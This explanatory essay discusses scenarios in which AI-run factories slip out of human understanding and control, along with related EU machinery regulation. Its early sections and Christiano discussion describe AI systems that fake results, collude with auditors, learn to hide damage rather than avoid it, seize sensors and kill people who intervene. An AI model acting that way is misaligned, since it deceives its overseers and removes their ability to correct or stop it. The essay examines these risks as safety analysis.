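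Some of the systems fake their results. One factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it had no real revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the city's communications so that everything seems fine. People respond sensibly by correcting the figures when they uncover a fraud and penalising the system responsible, so it learns that it gains little from good figures that an investigation will overturn the next year. They also add satellites, more cameras, and auditors to check the existing auditors.

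By the third stage, the automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Researchers can check the machines' designs only by experiment, and whole academic fields study machines that AI designed. Chief executives can talk about their companies only because AI assistants supply the talking points.

Finally, machines build the sensors and the communications network and carry out the audits. If someone raises an alarm, people can ask one kind of AI auditor, which finds no problem, or a more suspicious kind, which always reports a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand. People who take a factory apart find huge numbers of robots and components. They can follow a piece of machinery along the supply chain but can't tell what it is for. Adrian Thompson and Paul Layzell never fully explained an evolved circuit of only 32 cells, which makes this scenario more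 plausible.

By this time, people have trained the machines thoroughly to ensure that nobody ever reports trouble. The machines eventually achieve this by seizing the sensors and data centres, feeding in images of perfect news, and stopping or killing anyone who tries to intervene.

### The last chance to shut the factories down

In the third stage, people still understand enough to shut everything down, either by scrapping the new factories or by leaving them idle while experts work out what is going on. But a country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its own AI systems can produce good forecasts of what would happen if China carried on. People also find it hard to point to any harm, because they have beautiful new homes and better products.

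At this stage, competition stops people from closing the factories. They know how to close one and many of them are frightened, but they have no agreement that would make closing it safe. Greater understanding might still help, because two rival governments would probably find it easier to agree on a pause if both could see the same specific fault. In the final stage, people no longer know whether they need to stop the machines, and the machines can prevent them from trying.

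Christiano explained in an interview with Daniel Filan why such delegation is hard to undo. Early on, people have no comparably efficient alternative, and by the time they do, the systems may have taken over the means by which people could have chosen it. He doesn't expect a heroic struggle, and compares humanity to someone who is very rich on paper but whose orders have no effect, and who can't find out whom to hold accountable.

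### Would performance reports be enough?

One reader liked the story but doubted that any single system running a mine or designing a machine would become impossible to explain. The reader argued that modern software is already enormously complex, yet somebody understands each layer. A future mining robot might look like a cross between an animal and a fractal, but people would still have reports on how much performance the design gave for its cost.

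Christiano called this the key question. He replied that reports of outcomes are a kind of understanding, "but it's basically the one I'm scared of". He thought such reports would make it hard to learn about dangers to the system as a whole, and that efforts to reduce near misses might turn those near misses into full-blown catastrophes.

Christiano's 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* gives an example of how this could happen. An AI system breaks a server, and people give it a low score. It might learn not to break servers, or it might learn to prevent anyone from recording the damage. Both would avoid the low score, and Christiano thinks it is very unclear which one training would produce. Suppose that 100 systems misbehave and people penalise them all. If 95 learn to behave and five learn to hide what they do, the number of reported incidents falls to zero, as it would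 if all 100 had learned to behave.

The reader's point about layers is true of today's factories, where UBTECH can leave the bearings to a bearing company. But this works only if the people at each layer keep up with changes and warn one another when a new part could affect the parts around it.

Other readers defended performance reports by arguing that a car, however complicated, is still a box on wheels, and that a program that designs cars has no reason to add the weight and cost of a hidden gun. They thought the program was much more likely to remove metal that no crash test requires, after which people would die in a kind of crash that nobody had tested. Human designers make the same mistake, but with AI the company could add that crash to its tests and have a new design within a week.

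That reply seems right for most products. Tests are often enough, as with NASA's antenna, and fast redesign makes it easier to recover from mistakes. But the company has to learn about the crash before it can redesign anything. Christiano worries about failures that never appear in the reports, or that leave nobody able to respond.

Another reader asked why an AI inspector wouldn't expose the machines' plot to earn a reward. Christiano agreed that people would train some systems to explain such risks, and that this would work as long as people could follow the explanation. In the story, the plot consists of steps that don't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. He admitted that this was one of the main ways the story was gloomier than his own expectations.

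In the 2023 talk, Christiano also said that it isn't inherently bad if only AI understands something. Most people already can't explain what happens in an Amazon warehouse, and trust that somebody can. Even in his optimistic futures, good AI systems keep bad ones in check. He put the chance of the bad outcomes at "tens of percent" and thought clear experimental evidence would probably appear in advance if the danger was real.

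### A backlog of unexplained changes

People at each layer can understand their machines only if they learn about changes as fast as the factories make them. The figures below are invented to illustrate the problem. Engineers can study up to 1,500 design changes a year, working out what each change does and why it is there. The factories make 1,000 changes in the first year, and the number doubles every year. Each year's backlog is the previous backlog plus the new changes, minus those the engineers have worked out.

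| Year | New design changes | Unexplained at the end of the year | Time to clear if changes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 2,000 | 500 | 4 months |
| 3 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2 years |
| 4 | 8,000 | 9,500 | More than 6 years |
| 5 | 16,000 | 24,000 | 16 years |

The engineers have time to spare in the first year, but they can't use it to study future changes. By the end of the third year, they have explained 4,000 of the 7,000 changes. They are working as hard as ever and know more than they did at the start, so they may not feel that they are falling behind.

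Engineers can shrink the backlog only by understanding changes faster than new ones arrive. Stopping all changes for two years would let them clear the 3,000 left after the third year, while the factories could keep producing existing designs. Hiring would help too, but if the factories kept making 4,000 changes a year, it would take almost three times the original number of engineers just to stop the backlog growing. Some of the backlog might also disappear as factories scrap machines that nobody ever understood.

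AI could speed up the engineers' work by drafting an explanation of each change for them to check. Suppose they could then check 6,000 explanations a year. If the factories kept making 4,000 changes a year, the backlog of 3,000 would be gone in 18 months. If the number of changes doubled again to 8,000, the backlog would still grow by 2,000 that year.

All of this depends on the explanations being right. If 5% of them were wrong and nobody noticed, 300 changes a year would be wrongly counted as explained. The official backlog could then fall to zero while the number of changes without a correct explanation kept growing.

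Engineers could look for the hidden backlog by choosing 100 explanations at random each year and reversing the changes they describe in a test plant. If all 100 explanations proved correct, the true error rate would probably be below 3%, though that could still mean up to 180 wrong explanations a year. The method wouldn't work for a part that takes 20 years to wear out, or for explanations that no engineer could follow. It also gives a trivial change, such as a new paint colour, the same weight as a dangerous one, such as closing the hole in a pen cap.

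### How fast robot production could double

Christiano guessed that his story would take somewhere between three and 30 years, starting from a world that was already "kind of weird", and he wrote it with about three in mind. Forethought, a research organisation, has since tried to estimate how fast the physical side could go. *The industrial explosion* describes three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, which Forethought argues could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
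2. Robots replace the workers. With current physical technology and full automation of mental work, the factories and robots could copy themselves about once a year.
3. Very small machines build things at the scale of molecules.

The second figure is close to the pace the NASA team assumed for its lunar factory, which was meant to copy itself once per working year. In a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week and the limits that natural resources might impose.

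In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder reached a similar annual figure by a different method. He used the US government's tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, and von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow by reinvesting its own output. He calculated that output could double roughly every year if robots did all the work. Allowing for the time it takes to build things, it would still double in well under two years. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months, or increase eightfold in five years.

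These are estimates of how fast a fully automated economy could grow once it existed. Binder assumes AI that can do any mental work a person can, and argues that such AI could also run the robots. The first doubling of overall output would take several years because there are so few robots to start with, and electricity generation alone would need about four years. His calculation also assumes that robots can replace workers throughout industry, which is far more than UBTECH's robots do at Liuzhou, where they carry boxes.

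Binder considers his estimate conservative because it uses the production methods of 2017, which suited human workers. Since it keeps those methods fixed, it doesn't directly measure the backlog of unexplained changes. Redesigning a single robot might add hundreds of changes to that backlog, even though a million faithful copies would add none. Binder expects the methods to change, because AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings and would develop new technology. If so, production and redesign would speed up together.

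The estimates also show how far a pause could set a country back. Binder says a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. A country that paused for two years to clear the backlog of 3,000 changes would lose nothing if it kept building the old designs and they were good enough. If it also stopped production, it could face a rival with four times its industry. Binder thinks regulation would slow such an economy but could hardly stop it, because "someone would say yes", and any country that allowed the robots would be vastly richer within a few years.

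### Critch's production web

Christiano published his story after reading a similar one by another AI researcher, Andrew Critch. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which software helps managers run their companies and eventually replaces them. Companies that automate less fall behind. The automated ones begin to trade mostly with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. In the terms used for the lunar factory, the web has full closure even though no single company does.

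Critch tells the story three times. In one version companies automate management first, and in another they automate engineering first. In the third, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports. All three end with the companies using up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. He wants to show that competition can produce the same result whichever company or program takes each step. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and that friend catches up.

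In the version with detailed reports, countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries either relax their rules or lose influence. When people ask governments to shut the web down, governments find that doing so would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Lawsuits don't help, because the test in competition law is whether consumers are better off, and goods are plentiful and cheap.

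In Christiano's story, machines corrupt the measurements, so people no longer know the results. The cheap goods in Critch's story can be real, and people could have accurate figures for prices and output without knowing what the companies were working towards.

A critic in the comments asked how this could happen if each company's AI was really trying to serve its shareholders. The critic argued that competition explains why companies produce and invest so much, but not why the proceeds stop reaching people. A loyal AI chief executive would surely tell the board where things were heading. Critch replied that the board would already have told the AI to check in less often, because meetings slowed the company down. Every board would want the others to stop giving this instruction but would be unable to arrange it.

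Critch explains in reply how understanding could be lost in small steps that each seem reasonable, but only partly explains why nobody reverses them. Boards that agree about the danger have a strong reason to make a deal. Critch accepts this and thinks research on how companies and countries could reach such deals is more urgent than further work on making each system obedient.

### Gradual disempowerment

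Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the argument from factories to the economy, culture and government. Governments and companies have always needed people's work, which gives them a reason to consider what people want. If AI does the work, that reason weakens. Changes in one area then reinforce changes in the others, because economic power shapes political decisions and the stories a society tells about itself. Kulveit and his colleagues think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible, even if each AI system does what its designers intended.

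This would be a problem even without a backlog. Engineers might understand every machine in the country and still have no way to make anyone listen. Their knowledge would give people oversight only if someone with the power to act also had a reason to care.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. It estimates that disasters of this kind are about a tenth as likely as an AI takeover or an extreme concentration of power. It also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. In the backlog illustration, they could easily do so in the second year, when four months' work would be enough, but by the fifth year it would take 16 years. The people in Christiano's story notice the danger while they can still stop, but they carry on anyway.

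In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes the more basic objection that Kulveit and his colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. In reality, people organise and fight over new technology, and they respond to what they believe about it, whether or not it is true. A bank can collapse because its customers wrongly think it is about to. In the same way, people might turn against automated factories while every report was still good.

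This kind of opposition would not require anyone to understand the factories, so it could be a safeguard after that understanding is lost. But frightened people would know no more than anyone else about which factories were dangerous, so they could close harmless ones and leave dangerous ones running. The opposition would also have to overcome the competition between countries that prevents a shutdown in Christiano's story.

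Christiano doubted that society would be as competent and united as his scenario assumed. He thought it likely that everything would be a mess much earlier, with AI systems committing fraud and people shouting at one another. That might be safer in one respect, because early, public failures would give people a reason to close the factories while they still could.

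## The European Union's rules on documenting machinery

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to write down how their machines work, for products from chainsaws to robot arms. These records can help inspectors identify dangerous factories so that a government can close them. The regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006.

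The regulation is meant to prevent injuries, not to preserve knowledge. But it also covers companies that build machines for their own use, so a factory in the EU that built robots to build more robots would have to document them even if it never sold one.

### What goes in the technical file

A manufacturer must put together a technical file before selling a machine or starting to use it. The table lists the file's main contents and the kind of knowledge each part preserves.

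| Contents of the file | Knowledge it preserves |
|---|---|
| Description of the machine and its use, with drawings of its parts and circuits | What the machine consists of |
| Explanations needed to understand the drawings and how the machine works | Some design rationale |
| Risk assessment, with the protective measures for each safety requirement and the risks that remain | Design rationale for safety features |
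| Calculations and test results | Knowledge of results |
| How the manufacturer ensures that finished machines match the design | Some process knowledge |
| Source code or programming logic of the safety software, where authorities need it to check compliance | How the safety software works |
| For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, a general description of the system's abilities, limits, development and testing | Some design rationale and knowledge of results |

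The manufacturer must keep the file for at least ten years after the machine goes on sale or into use. National authorities can ask for it if they give reasons, but they can demand source code only if they need it to check that the machine meets the safety requirements.

The European Union defines source code as the currently installed version of the software, written in a programming language that people can understand. The billions of numbers in a neural network hardly fit that definition. Even with ordinary code, an inspector would need something like David A. Wheeler's compiler check to be sure that the program in the machine came from the source code in the file.

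The machine itself must collect evidence of any change to its software, and the log of safety software versions must go back five years. If the machine's behaviour evolves as it works, its safety software must also record data on its decisions, which the company must keep for one year. At the lunar factory's pace of two years per machine generation, a company could lawfully delete some of the data on one generation's decisions before the next generation started work.

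### Machines that change their own behaviour

The strictest rules cover safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, such as a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot before it hits them. For most machines, including ordinary industrial robots, the manufacturer can do its own conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets the safety requirements. For a self-evolving safety function, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess products.

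The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a neural network counts if it finishes learning before the machine goes on sale. The law firm Gowling WLG reads the rule broadly in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), which advises that any machine that uses machine learning for a safety function will need a notified body.

The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in advance, and the machine must not change its own settings in a way that could be dangerous, even while it is learning. A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Where relevant, it must communicate to its operators what it is about to do and why.

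The rules on stopping are firmer than the rules on explanation. The stop control must take priority over the start controls, and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the command. If several machines work together, the stop controls must be able to halt all related equipment that could be dangerous if it kept running. Manufacturers in the EU will therefore have to design against the NASA team's "unpluggability problem", and operators will be able to stop a machine without understanding it.

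### A gripper redesigned overnight

Factories change their machines after buying them, so the law needs a rule for when an altered machine counts as a new one. The European Union calls such a change a substantial modification. It is a physical or digital change to a machine already on sale or in use, and it must meet three conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
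3. Dealing with that danger requires either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Anyone who makes a substantial modification to a machine in the course of business legally becomes the manufacturer of the modified machine, with all of a manufacturer's duties.

Suppose a company in Germany assembles gearboxes on a line of robots that it bought from another manufacturer and connected itself. One night, the factory's software designs a gripper that can carry two gearboxes instead of one. Machines make the gripper and fit it to a robot, and the software moves two workstations closer together to save time.

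The legal result depends on details that the software may not have considered:

| Overnight change | Does the company have to document the robot or line as a new machine? |
|---|---|
| Softer pads on the gripper, with the same load | No |
| A heavier load that the robot's instructions allow | Probably not, because the manufacturer foresaw it |
| A heavier load beyond those instructions, which requires a light barrier wired into the safety controls | Yes |
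| A new layout within limits that the company planned when it built the line | Probably not |
| A substantial modification to a self-evolving system that detects people | Yes, with a notified body |

In the third case, the company must assess the risks, write a technical file and check the robot's conformity before the robot goes back to work. It must also attach the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, and someone must sign a declaration of conformity.

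The software can't take on these duties, because a manufacturer has to be a person or an organisation. An employee signs for the company and gives their name and position. The regulation doesn't require that employee to understand the gripper, and it doesn't stop the company from having a program draft the risk assessment and the file. A manager could therefore sign without having read either. The company would be legally responsible for the gripper even if nobody there knew why it has its shape.

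The assembly line is a harder case. Machines that people arrange and control to work as a whole count as one machine, and this company built the line for its own use, so it is already the line's manufacturer. If the company planned from the start for the line to rearrange itself, a new layout may not be a substantial modification. The original risk assessment must cover any hazards the company could foresee from the line's intended evolution, but it is unclear how specific the plan has to be. An inspector could check a plan that says "Stations may move within the marked area but must stay 1.5 metres apart", but not one that says only "The software may improve the layout".

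It is also unclear who carried out the modification if the design software belongs to another company and runs on that company's computers. The gripper might need its own file as "interchangeable equipment", a legal category for devices that give a machine a new function. That category excludes tools, and a gripper could arguably be either.

The most important gap for human understanding concerns small changes. The definition of a substantial modification refers to a single modification, and leaves open whether small ones add up to a substantial one. Suppose the software makes one change every night, and one in 50 is substantial. After a year, the company has had to document about seven changes as new machines, but not the other 358 or so. Each of those might be harmless, but together they could leave a factory that looks little like its drawings. A company could let such changes build up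 for years without breaking this rule, though a sensible one would keep its own records.

Even a complete file on the gripper would not have to explain how the software arrived at the design. A program that only designs parts is probably neither a machine nor a safety component, so the company might not have to document it at all.

### The AI Act and the amendment of 2026

The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has stronger rules on explanation. Article 11 requires the developer of a high-risk AI system to keep up-to-date technical documentation that includes the main design choices and the reasons for them. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its abilities and limits, override it and stop it. These articles were due to apply to some AI safety systems in machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation.

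The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. Articles 11 and 14 no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which have to apply by 2 August 2028. (An earlier amendment, from 2024, dealt with emergencies.)

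| Where the AI system is | When the AI Act's documentation and oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as some biometric systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Products still directly under the AI Act, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Not directly, but matching rules must apply by 2 August 2028 |

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from a trade association for technology companies, welcomes the change and claims that ending the double assessment will save a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in its first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* warns that machinery will go two years without equivalent AI-specific safeguards. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record that would help explain why.

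That warning is partly right, because the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on bias and the quality of training data. But some AI rules will apply to machinery before 2028. From January 2027, a brake with self-evolving behaviour will need to be assessed by a notified body and have a log of its safety decisions. The AI Act's rules for medical devices don't start before August 2028 either.

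EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains that the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, and that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. That wording could matter a great deal for documenting the reasons for design choices. The Commission has the power to change the annex of safety requirements, but not the one that lists the technical file's contents. It might still get those reasons into the file indirectly, because manufacturers must document how they meet each safety requirement.

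### Could another team rebuild the machine?

The Machinery Regulation preserves the reasons for safety features better than it preserves any other kind of design rationale. If ballpoint pens counted as machines, their technical documentation would probably explain the hole in the cap, because it is a safety feature, but would be much less likely to explain the thickness of the ink. This is useful, but a team that wanted to make the pen again would also need to know about the ink.

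For a simple machine such as a circular saw, the drawings, explanations and test results might be enough for a competent team to build a working copy. A humanoid robot would be far harder to copy this way. Its manufacturer buys the bearings and motors, and does not have to record how the suppliers make them. The software that lets the robot walk could also be missing from the file unless it performs a safety function. The manufacturer also does not have to list every temperature, pressure and supplier that the factory depends on. Even accurate records can leave out a condition that nobody noticed, such as the impurity in Fogbank.

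The law requires companies to keep these files for at least ten years. The need for Fogbank returned after about that long, so a company that kept its files only for the required period could discard them just as they were needed again. Authorities that see a file must normally protect its trade secrets, so another company couldn't simply ask them for a copy.

An authority could test a file by giving it, in confidence, to outside engineers and asking them to make a part or safely change one. Conformity assessment doesn't include this test. A notified body may examine the file and a sample machine, but it checks whether the design is safe, and it can do that without being able to build another machine.

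### Territory and enforcement

The rules apply to machines that companies sell or start using in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is. Heute's *Mähroboter*, a news report about robot lawnmowers, notes that Chinese manufacturers face the same rules as German ones and that importers will have more duties. So if UBTECH sells a robot in the EU, the importer must make sure that a technical file exists for the robot, but the EU's rules don't cover the assembly line in Liuzhou that made it.

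Great Britain is making its own decisions about the new rules. A Northern Ireland Assembly note confirms that Northern Ireland will follow the Machinery Regulation, including the 2026 amendment, under the Windsor Framework, its post-Brexit arrangement with the EU. The regulation exempts machines specially designed for military or police use, and research machines meant for temporary use in laboratories. Machines on the market before 20 January 2027 can stay in use under the old rules.

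Authorities will investigate a machine if they have good reason to think it dangerous. They can order a company to supply a missing file or finish an incomplete one, and if it doesn't, they can restrict sales or have the machines recalled. They can also make a company withdraw a dangerous machine even if its paperwork is in order. Each member state sets its own penalties, which may include criminal ones for serious breaches.

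Most manufacturers assess their own machines, so an authority may never look at a machine's documentation unless something goes wrong. In a factory where software redesigns the equipment every night, the software might have replaced a gripper involved in an accident several times before an inspector arrived.
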